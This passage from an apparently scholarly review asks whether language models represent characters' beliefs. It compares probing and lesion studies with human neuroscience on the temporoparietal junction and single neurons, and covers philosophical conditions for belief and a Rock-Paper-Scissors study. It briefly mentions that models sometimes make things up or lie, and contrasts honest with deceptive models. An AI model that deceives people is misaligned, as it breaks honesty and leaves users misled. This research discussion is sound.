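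It is also debatable how specialised the parts should be. *On Emergent Social World Models* uses new localiser stories and presents its results as evidence that theory of mind works together with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If so, disabling theory-of-mind units should also make a model worse at understanding hints and sarcasm, and that loss would not be evidence that the units had been misidentified. The photograph task avoids this difficulty because it involves no mind and no implied meaning.

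A small change would add such a control to the parameter study. Its third step excludes parameters that matter for web text, but most web text doesn't resemble a short story in which somebody moves an object. Researchers could also exclude the parameters that matter for false-photograph stories, then damage only those that remain. Researchers who disable units could instead use a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separately interpretable features, and disable one feature at a time, since a single unit may take part in many features. With either method, a large loss on belief questions with little or no loss on photograph questions would be much better evidence of parts that specialise in mental states.

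## Comparison with the human brain

The false-photograph stories used to select units in language models come from research on people. *People thinking about thinking people* (Saxe and Kanwisher, 2003) used them to test whether any brain region responds specifically when someone thinks about another person's mental states. The study used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

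### The temporoparietal junction

In the first experiment, 25 adults read stories of about 36 words. Some stories described an action based on a false belief, and others required an inference about a hidden physical process, such as melting or rusting. In 22 of the adults, the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded more strongly to the belief stories. The region also responded more to ordinary human actions than to descriptions of objects, so it doesn't respond only to false beliefs.

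The belief stories also differed from the others in involving an outdated representation and in involving people. A second experiment tested whether either difference explained the response. In seven people who took part in both experiments, the signal rose by 1.6% for stories about false beliefs but only 0.7% for stories about outdated photographs or maps. Participants answered the photograph questions slightly more slowly, so the belief questions were probably not harder. Descriptions of people's clothes, hair and faces did not produce a stronger response than descriptions of objects. The localiser tests on language models did not include this last control.

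Later studies repeatedly found the same areas. Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013), in *Functional neuroimaging of theory of mind*, counted well over 400 papers and described the regions as remarkably consistent across people and tasks. A meta-analysis, *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, links thinking about beliefs to the TPJ on both sides of the brain, the precuneus, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and parts of the temporal lobes.

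### Tom's jar and single neurons

A voxel, the smallest unit of a brain scan, can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. For *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded individual neurons in patients who were awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulators. In the main task, they recorded 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the upper inner side of the frontal lobe, from eleven patients with movement disorders (seven with essential tremor, three with Parkinson's disease and one with dystonia). Four more patients did additional tests, which added 112 neurons.

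The patients listened to short stories. In one, the patient and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the patient moves the jar to a cupboard. The researchers then asked a question and tried to predict the type of story or question from the neurons' activity. Guessing would score 50% on every comparison in the table.

| What the decoder had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A question about where Tom thinks the jar is, or where it is in a photograph | 83% |
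| A false belief (the jar moves after Tom leaves), or a true one (it stays in place) | 78% |
| A false belief, or a true one because Tom watches the move through a window | 77% |
| An outdated photograph or an accurate one, after training on beliefs | 50% |
| The patient's own imagined false belief or a true one, after training on others' beliefs | 49% |

The 78% result could come from neurons that only register whether the jar moved. The version with the window makes this unlikely, because the jar moves but Tom's belief is still true. The photographs help rule out another explanation, since a decoder for any mismatch between past and present should have worked on them too. BigToM lacks these controls.

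The patients always knew where the jar was, so the researchers also had to separate Tom's belief from the patient's own knowledge. The same story could be followed by a question about either, so patients couldn't prepare one answer in advance. The four additional patients also judged whether beliefs of their own were true or false. The false ones had to be imaginary, because nobody can hold a belief while knowing it is false.

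Jamali and colleagues describe the neurons that predicted others' beliefs as largely distinct from those that predicted the patient's own. The counts don't show two separate populations, though. Of the 112 neurons, 30 predicted others' beliefs, 31 predicted the patient's own, and 10 did both. If the two properties were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

112 × (30/112) × (31/112) ≈ 8.3

The overlap is therefore roughly what chance would produce. The decoder's failure to transfer is better evidence that the activity differs between the two kinds of belief.

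The neurons' activity was also related to the patients' answers. The researchers decoded true and false beliefs from it with 72% accuracy when patients answered correctly and 56% when they answered wrongly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change the activity. In Mistral, by contrast, probes recovered the protagonist's label much more often than the model answered false-belief questions correctly.

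In 2023, the researchers corrected the recording locations. The neurons were further back and further to the side than first reported, probably near or outside the areas that brain scans associate with theory of mind. Neurons that distinguish true from false beliefs may therefore also exist outside those areas.

### Seen, heard or guessed

Perceptual access is a confound in belief probes, but human theory-of-mind regions also carry information about how someone came to know something. In *Thinking about seeing*, Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014) played stories to 13 sighted adults and nine who had been blind from birth. In each story, someone learned something either by sight (for example, from a friend's worried face) or by hearing (from the friend's worried voice).

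The average response in the TPJ was equally strong for both kinds of story, so the researchers looked at the pattern across voxels. They split each person's data in half and compared the patterns:

index = average correlation within a condition − average correlation across conditions

A positive index means that two sets of stories about seeing produce more similar patterns than a set about seeing and a set about hearing. After a standard transformation of the correlations, the index in the right TPJ was about 0.15 in sighted people and 0.17 in blind people. Both values were small and only just statistically significant, but the evidence was stronger when the researchers combined the groups. When they searched the whole brain in the combined data, they found the distinction between seeing and hearing only in the right TPJ.

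The experiment distinguishes seeing from hearing, and the character learns something in both cases. It therefore shows that the region carries one kind of information about perceptual access, but not that it carries information about whether the protagonist noticed the change, which is what BigToM varies.

The result in blind people suggests that a representation of how others see can develop without any experience of sight, perhaps partly from what sighted people say. This weakens the argument that a language model could never represent seeing because it has never seen anything. But blind people have other senses, act in the world and form beliefs of their own, so the result doesn't settle whether a language model could develop such a representation.

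In a follow-up, *Mentalizing regions represent distributed, continuous, and abstract dimensions of others' beliefs*, Koster-Hale, Richardson and colleagues (2017) also varied how good the character's evidence was. For example, a woman concludes that a wolf is outside after seeing either large, fresh paw prints in good light or old marks in dim light, which justify the same belief less well. Patterns in the right TPJ distinguished strong from weak evidence in a group of 17 people. The TPJ on both sides distinguished seeing from hearing, and part of the medial prefrontal cortex distinguished happy from unhappy outcomes, which the 2014 study had not found in any theory-of-mind region.

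The paw-print example would also be a useful test for language models. The woman believes there is a wolf in both versions, so a probe that distinguishes the versions must detect something other than the content of her belief. Researchers could then change the model's activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model predicts that she will act less confidently.

### Language without theory of mind

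In people, the regions that process language are largely separate from those that process mental states. Paunov, Blank and Fedorenko (2019), in *Functionally distinct language and Theory of Mind networks are synchronized at rest*, note that people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, can still reason about what others think. They found that the two networks are distinct but that their activity rises and falls together to some extent. In *Differential tracking of linguistic vs. mental state content in naturalistic stimuli*, Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022) found that the networks also respond differently when people follow richer, more natural material.

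The language network responds more to false-belief stories than to photograph stories, but this does not appear to reflect reasoning about beliefs. Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*, using data from 151 people and adding a non-verbal task with a short Pixar film. The theory-of-mind network responded to mental content in both tasks, but the language network did so only in the verbal one. On a poster about the study, Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2023) report that differences in the stories' language explained 84% of the language network's effect in the verbal task.

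The localiser tests on language models also contrasted belief stories with photograph stories, so similar differences may have affected which units they selected.

An adult brain can process language in one network and mental states in another, so fluent language is weak evidence of theory of mind. But this separation doesn't show what either network needed in order to develop, so it doesn't rule out learning theory of mind from text. A language model learns everything by predicting text, which may not require it to process language and mental states separately.

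Testing a text-only model for the same separation is difficult because damaging its language ability also stops it from understanding the story and the question. A model that takes video would be more suitable. Researchers could disable its language units, show it a GridToM video in which a closed door keeps a triangle from seeing a move, and check whether a probe can still read the triangle's belief. If it can, the model's representation of that belief does not depend on its language units.

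### Predicting brain responses from Gemma

Another approach uses a model's activations to predict activity in the brain. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used scans of eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. The researchers gave the same sentences to Gemma-2-2B, a small base model from 2024, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its layer 12 activations into features. They then predicted each voxel's response to a sentence as a weighted sum:

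response = b + w₀ × surprisal + Σ w_k f_k

Surprisal measures how unexpected the words are to the model, f_k is the average strength of feature k over the sentence, and the weights are fitted separately for each voxel. The features predicted responses about as well as the full activations, and many are easier to interpret.

Most of the predictable differences between voxels came from how hard a sentence was to process and how abstract its meaning was. But one group of voxels responded reliably without following either pattern. The features that best predicted their responses were about people, including their emotions, relationships and actions. The researchers searched for more voxels with this profile and found it clearly in five of the eight participants. In those five, 143 of the 178 matching voxels were in the part of the left temporoparietal junction usually associated with theory of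 mind, compared with 20 of 86 other well-predicted voxels.

The study does not isolate theory-of-mind regions. Lepori and colleagues did not give participants a theory-of-mind localiser, so they relied on a map of where such regions usually are in other people. They also examined only the left hemisphere, although the evidence on seen and heard information is clearest in the right hemisphere. The sentences weren't designed to vary what anyone believes. A region that responds to people in general could produce these results, whereas the region that Saxe and Kanwisher found responded no more to physical descriptions of people than to objects.

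This method may also miss details as specific as one character's belief about a jar, because it averages a model's activations over a sentence and a brain's activity over a voxel. In the language network, the most general features, the first 128 of about 32,000, gave the best predictions. Lepori and colleagues mention two other 2026 studies that use sparse autoencoders, one on how meaning is organised across the cortex and one on recordings from inside the skull. Going by their descriptions, neither study is about belief.

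### Selective units are not surprising

Jamali, Williams and Cai made the simplest comparison, between single neurons in the brain and single units in language models. Some neurons and some units differ in activity between kinds of belief story, but this is weak evidence that brains and models work alike.

Any system that answers true-belief and false-belief questions differently must differ internally between them at some point. Suppose that information about whether a belief is false lies along a direction v, spread over thousands of units. If δ is the distance along v between the averages for the two kinds of story, v_i is unit i's share of the direction, and σ is the noise in each unit, then comparing n stories of each kind gives an expected t-value of roughly

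t_i = (δ v_i / σ) × √(n/2)

With a hundred times as many stories, the value becomes ten times larger. Given enough stories, almost any unit that contributes to the direction will look selective, even if none is specialised for beliefs. The same applies to neurons. In the main task, 49 of 212 neurons passed the researchers' test, whereas about 5 would have passed by chance. This shows that the information is present, but not that carrying it is those neurons' function.

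The choice of units in the residual stream is also partly arbitrary. In models such as Llama, one could rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust the parameters to match, and the model would give the same answers with different units being selective. A brain has no equivalent operation because each neuron is a physical cell with its own connections.

### Do the patterns match?

A stricter comparison is whether brains and models treat the same situations as similar. There is little evidence on this, and some of it points to a difference. In humans, the decoder for Tom's beliefs failed on photographs, and stories about photographs produced a much weaker response in the TPJ than stories about beliefs. In three small language models, however, largely the same subspace switches answers from what is true to either what someone believes or what a painting shows.

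The two results measure slightly different things, because the decoder distinguishes false from true beliefs while the subspace selects between a belief and a fact. A closer comparison would look at the content of the belief. The neurons' activity predicted an item's group, such as food or containers, with 64% accuracy. Researchers could train a decoder for these groups on questions about what Tom thinks and test it on questions about a photograph. If it worked on the photograph questions, the neurons would have something like the value slot that models use for both beliefs and facts.

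To compare patterns of activity, researchers could give people and models the same stories, varying whether the character saw or heard the evidence, how strong it was, and whether the resulting belief was true. They would measure how much the activity differs between every pair of stories, then check whether the pairs that differ most in the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ) also differ most in the model. They would need to control the wording carefully, because the words "saw" and "heard" alone would make the model's activity differ between many of the stories.

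### No known human computation to compare

The third question is whether people and models work out a belief in the same way. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Prakash and colleagues proposed a sequence of lookbacks and named the layers and tokens involved. The brain studies show where and when information is present, but not the steps that produce it.

Psychologists don't agree on those steps either. Some think people understand another mind by simulating it, using their own experiences. Others think people apply an intuitive theory of how beliefs, desires and actions relate. The findings in blind people favour the second view, at least for how people understand seeing. Chandra and colleagues propose that such a theory resembles a small programming language with built-in terms like "thinks", "knows" and "wants", which a person can combine into a model of any social situation. They present this as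 a way to state theories of mind precisely, but researchers still disagree about what kind of thing a theory of mind is.

There is also a reason to expect differences. A lookback works because the activations at every earlier token stay available, unchanged, when the question arrives. A person who has just heard a story has no known record of that kind and must rely on memory. The timing of neural activity could show how much this difference matters. The patients didn't know which question was coming, so researchers could try to decode Tom's belief from activity before the question began. Success would suggest that people work out the belief while they listen. If the signal appeared only after the question named Tom, the process would be closer to a lookback.

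## Whether this amounts to tracking minds

Whether a language model represents Noor's belief as a belief, and not just as one of two kinds of milk in the story, is a separate question from whether the model has beliefs of its own. Most three-year-olds, for example, have plenty of beliefs but fail false-belief tasks. The program that You and colleagues built can work out what Anna thinks Ben thinks by searching a list of who saw each event, but few people would say that it has any beliefs.

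### What the "self" label measures

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024) bases the "self" in its title on the oracle's labels. A researcher could write all of these labels from the story alone, before choosing a model to test, so they can't describe what any particular model believes.

To find a model's own beliefs, researchers need cases where the model is wrong. Suppose a model processes the story as if the swap from oat milk to almond milk had never happened. A probe for the model's own belief should then give "oat milk". The oracle's label would still be "almond milk", and the researchers would count the probe's answer as a mistake.

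Fiction complicates this further, because someone who reads about Noor doesn't believe that her pitcher exists, but accepts that it does for the sake of the story. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists this attitude, supposition, separately from belief. A story that contradicts general knowledge could separate supposition from belief. For example, the story could be set in a world where the capital of France is Lyon, and Noor could have a misprinted atlas that gives it as Marseille.

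| Statement | Noor's label | Oracle's label | True in the real world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Marseille | True | False | No |
| The capital of France is Lyon | False | True | No |
| The capital of France is Paris | False | False | Yes |

A probe trained on the oracle's label in ordinary stories would be detecting what is true in the story if it picked out Lyon here, and something closer to what the model itself represents as true if it picked out Paris. BigToM can't distinguish these possibilities, because Noor's pitcher has no real counterpart to compare it with.

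*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes closer to measuring a model's own beliefs. It finds that models tend to retract a wrong answer when their activations represent the answer as incorrect, and that retraction follows this internal representation even when it doesn't match the facts. Steering a model towards treating its answer as correct suppressed retraction, while steering it the other way strongly promoted retraction. The measured state can therefore be mistaken and still affect what the model does, as a belief can.

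### Four conditions for a belief

Economists and philosophers often infer beliefs from choices. When someone chooses between a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it snows, their choice shows which they think is more likely. This method is unreliable for a language model, which can't collect the dollar and may have no preference for money. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that asking the model directly is also unreliable, because models sometimes make things up or lie.

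The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in a model's activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*. When we expect the model to know the answer, the state should usually match the truth, so it should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true. But accuracy alone proves little. In their earlier work, the two philosophers retested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had also trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned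 something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. The false-belief stories in BigToM carry a similar risk, since "does not see" coincides with a mistaken belief.

*Coherence* requires the state to respect logic and meaning. A model that marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true should also mark the two joined by "and" as true, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup". If p(s) is the probability that a probe assigns to a sentence s, one part of the condition is

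p(s) + p(not s) ≈ 1

Researchers can check whether a probe is coherent without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities the probe assigns to "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. However, many properties besides truth are coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "believed by most Westerners" and "true in some other possible world". Noor's belief about the pitcher is also as consistent as the facts are, so a coherent probe could be reading her belief, the truth in the story or the model's own belief.

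*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. The evidence for this was mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this condition as partly practical, because a model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them that researchers could find and use.

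The last condition is *use*, which requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend the newspaper instead. This is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

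### Evidence on models' own beliefs

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested language models against all four conditions, using controlled linear probes trained on the residual stream and on single attention heads.

| Condition | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether probes separate true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied to other datasets | Moderate |
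| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data | Truth directions consistent across domains |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that these heads fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does.

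This is progress since the failure on negations, but coherence remains the weak point, and it matters most for deciding whether a state represents truth or something that merely overlaps with it. The result on use also depends on how behaviour changed, because many directions can alter a model's output, as the steering experiments on false-belief questions showed. In the umbrella example, behaviour has to change in the particular way that a false belief would explain.

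Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish a model's internal representations from its dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, but they consider the overall evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions inconclusive. A model can contain a lot of information about the world without any of it guiding the model's actions as beliefs do. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* also holds that looking inside a model is not enough without evidence about its behaviour.

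A model could meet all four conditions for its own beliefs and still be unable to work out Noor's.

### The conditions applied to somebody else's belief

The four conditions need some changes before they apply to beliefs that a model attributes to a character. Noor's belief is false, so accuracy has to mean matching what she would reasonably believe on her evidence, not matching the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein considered reasonableness as a condition for a model's own beliefs but rejected it because it is hard to test, since it is unclear what a model should believe after reading much of the internet. This difficulty mostly disappears with a character, because the researcher writes the story and decides what the character sees.

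A condition on how attributed beliefs are revised also makes sense. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's own beliefs should change over time, partly because methods for measuring this are immature. The question can't be left open for attributed beliefs, because the comparison between true-belief and false-belief stories depends on how those beliefs change.

| Condition | What it requires for Noor's belief | Best evidence so far | Main gap |
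|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches what she would believe on her evidence | Swaps that control answers in the two-colour and painting texts | Probes tested on stories without BigToM's shortcuts |
| Coherence | Fits with her other beliefs | Little | Negated, combined and reworded statements |
| Uniformity | Works however she learned the fact | Stated beliefs and beliefs based on sight share a value slot | Hearing and inference |
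| Use | Drives predictions of what she does | A steering direction from belief questions slightly improved answers about actions | Swaps tested on action questions |
| Revision | Changes when she learns more, and only then | GPT-4o-mini's answers about repainted objects | The same test on activations |

If a model's state for "Noor believes it is oat milk" affects only its answer to "What does Noor believe?", the model may have learned only how to complete sentences that contain "believes". A belief should also affect what the model expects her to do, in combination with what she wants. If the customer is allergic to almonds, the model should expect Noor to serve the drink if she missed the swap and pour it away if she saw it. Steele and colleagues state that their texts don't test predictions of action, and they take no position on whether their findings meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.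 There is some reason to doubt that their findings would extend to predictions of action, since in one small model the subspace that controlled the colour it reported had no effect on the colour it used in reasoning.

The shared value slot is also weaker evidence of uniformity than it appears, because it holds facts as well as beliefs and so would probably be the same however Noor learned about the milk. The routers separate belief from fact, but the main experiments on them used only beliefs that the text states outright. A more informative experiment would train a router on stated beliefs and test it on stories in which Noor sees the swap, hears about it or finds the empty carton.

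On revision, GPT-4o-mini's answers about repainted objects mostly changed when they should, but nobody has traced the change inside that model.

### The deflationary case

Some people reject the idea that language models track minds before looking at any such evidence. Trott and colleagues call this position "axiomatic rejection". On this view, a language model can't reason about mental states because it has no body, no agency and no place in a social world, so passing a false-belief task can't show that it has the ability.

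Herrmann and Levinstein reject the related argument that a language model only predicts the next word. They say it confuses what training rewards with how the trained system achieves it. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet people ended up tracking the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model trained to predict text might track characters' beliefs because these affect what happens next in a story, but whether it does is an empirical question.

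The stronger deflationary argument accepts the experimental results. Models bind characters to objects much as they bind the items in any list, and they store believed and real colours in the same format. The switch that selects a believed colour is largely the same one that selects a painted or remembered colour. Lesion studies have not reliably found parts that serve only beliefs. On this view, binding and switching fully explain the models' answers, without any representation of minds.

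Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to illustrate why passing a test may not show the ability it is meant to measure. In the mirror test, an animal seems to recognise its reflection if it touches a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that animals pass in the same way. In a subtler example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

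The argument from shared parts is persuasive about binding and switching, but it doesn't establish that models never track minds. People also use general abilities, such as memory and language, when they think about beliefs. A process made of general-purpose parts can still be about beliefs if it connects what a character could see, hear or infer to what the model then attributes to her. The painting stories require this connection, whereas switching between stated colours doesn't. In those stories the answer does depend on what Carol saw, but Steele and colleagues leave locating that step inside the model to future work. The deflationary view is therefore best supported for the parts that researchers have studied most closely.

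Beliefs differ from photographs in a way that could provide a sharper test. Suppose Noor's coworker owns the café, but Noor doesn't know this. A photograph of the coworker in the kitchen is also a photograph of the owner in the kitchen, whatever anyone knows. But Noor can believe that her coworker is in the kitchen without believing that the owner is. Researchers could ask a model whether the photograph shows the owner in the kitchen, and whether Noor believes the owner is there. A model that only switches from reality to some alternative scene should give the same answer to both questions. So should one that only matches words, because neither the photograph's description nor Noor's belief mentions the owner. If a model answered yes about the photograph and no about the belief, it would be using something that applies to beliefs and not to pictures. Researchers could then look for the activations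 responsible.

### The functionalist reply

A functionalist can accept every finding in the deflationary argument and still reject its conclusion. If a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, the parts that play that role can be simple and have other uses. Tracking minds might consist in using those parts in the right way.

Much depends on what the right way is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism by itself doesn't settle whether an artificial system can have beliefs, because somebody first has to specify the role. One method comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Take the things that everyone assumes about beliefs and desires, replace the words "belief" and "desire" with variables, and ask whether anything fits the resulting description. A very simplified version is:

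There are states B and D such that seeing that p is true usually causes B(p), and B(p) together with D(q) usually causes actions that would make q true if p were true.

In a person, B is belief and D is desire. Seeing oat milk poured into the pitcher causes Noor to have B(the pitcher contains oat milk). Together with D(the customer gets oat milk), this belief causes her to pour from the pitcher.

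On Lewis's description, a model has beliefs of its own only if its states play these roles in its own behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* argues that many theories allow this for language agents, systems built around a language model that store their plans and information as written sentences. That argument doesn't automatically carry over to a bare model completing a story. To track Noor's mind, a model instead needs internal stand-ins for her belief and desire that affect each other and the predicted action as the real states would. Changing what Noor sees should change the stand-in for her belief, and changing that stand-in should change the action the model predicts, depending on what she wants.

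*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a cautious functionalist view of models' own mental states. On this view, a model that meets well-defined functional conditions for belief has a real mental property, even if it is much thinner than a person's belief. It might involve no experience, for example, or be less connected to other states. The same idea could apply to the beliefs a model attributes to others. A model could represent "Noor believes it is oat milk" in a thin but real sense without understanding everything that people understand about believing.

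The reply removes an objection but doesn't supply the missing evidence. On Lewis's approach, a state has to play its role in perception, desire and action together, and no experiment has yet followed one internal state through all three. The router evidence has a further problem. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes propositions, which can be true or false, from attitudes towards them, such as belief, desire and hope. In these terms, the value slot holds part of a proposition, and the router would have to mark the attitude. A router that marks a colour as "not the real colour" doesn't do this, because it would mark the colour Anna believes the cup to be and the colour she wants it to be in the same way.

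How much should a mind-tracking model resemble a person? Besides giving the same answers as people and using the same computation, Hu and colleagues describe a third and stricter sense of having theory of mind, in which that computation is also a theory of how mental states cause actions. Someone with such a theory can run it backwards to infer a belief from what a person does:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief)

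Designers of Bayesian models of communication build in terms for beliefs. One such model is the Rational Speech Act framework, which Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, set out to compare with language models. Language models have no such terms built in, so researchers have to find out whether training produced anything equivalent.

Hu and colleagues use people as the standard in all three senses, but a functionalist needn't accept that standard. If people understand others mainly by simulating them, a model with an explicit theory of belief and desire would compute differently from people. It would fail to match them in the second sense but could still track minds.

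### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Everything so far concerns predictions about characters in texts. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they only test prediction. It calls the ability to predict what another agent will do *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that agent *functional* theory of mind. We usually assume that people who can predict someone's actions will use that ability to adapt to them, but language models may not. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as a gap between knowing and doing.

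Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. They measured how often the model could predict that move and how much it lost by not playing the best reply. The loss is the average regret per round:

regret = (1/T) Σ (r*_t − r_t)

Here T is the number of rounds, r*_t is the reward for the best strategy in round t, and r_t is the reward the model got. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best strategy earns 1 per round and random play earns 0 on average, for a regret of 1. The researchers also calculated what the regret would have been if the model had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

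| Player | Opponent's move predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2-70B predicted the opponent's move almost every time but played hardly better than chance. Its predictions therefore failed one of the four conditions, the one on use. So even an internal state that perfectly represented an opponent's plan might have no effect on the model's own decisions.

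The simple learning program predicts moves by counting how often each has occurred and learns which replies work best. It beats Llama-2 and Mixtral on functional theory of mind, yet it contains nothing that stands for a belief or an intention. Riemer and colleagues define theory of mind by the problem it solves, and say that an agent can solve that problem without any explicit model of another's mental state. On this definition, the program has theory of mind, at least for this game. A functionalist who follows Lewis would disagree, because nothing in the program plays the role of the opponent's belief or desire.

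Models also play poorly for reasons unrelated to other minds. When the researchers told Llama-3-70B-Instruct what its opponent was about to do, its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was still 0.24. It no longer had anything to predict, so it must have had trouble turning the information into a good move. When they instead gave it three worked examples of good reasoning, its regret fell to 0.12. The researchers attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds. Hu and colleagues warn that such extra demands in false-belief tests can also make a model fail even if it represents the belief correctly.

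DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, showed the opposite gap. It played slightly better than the learning program but correctly predicted its opponent's move only 64% of the time. Its prompts used the ordinary names of the moves, which may have helped. It did much worse against an opponent that responds to its moves, with a regret of 0.91. So a model can play well against a fixed opponent without predicting its moves accurately, and its activations might represent the opponent poorly even when it plays nearly perfectly.
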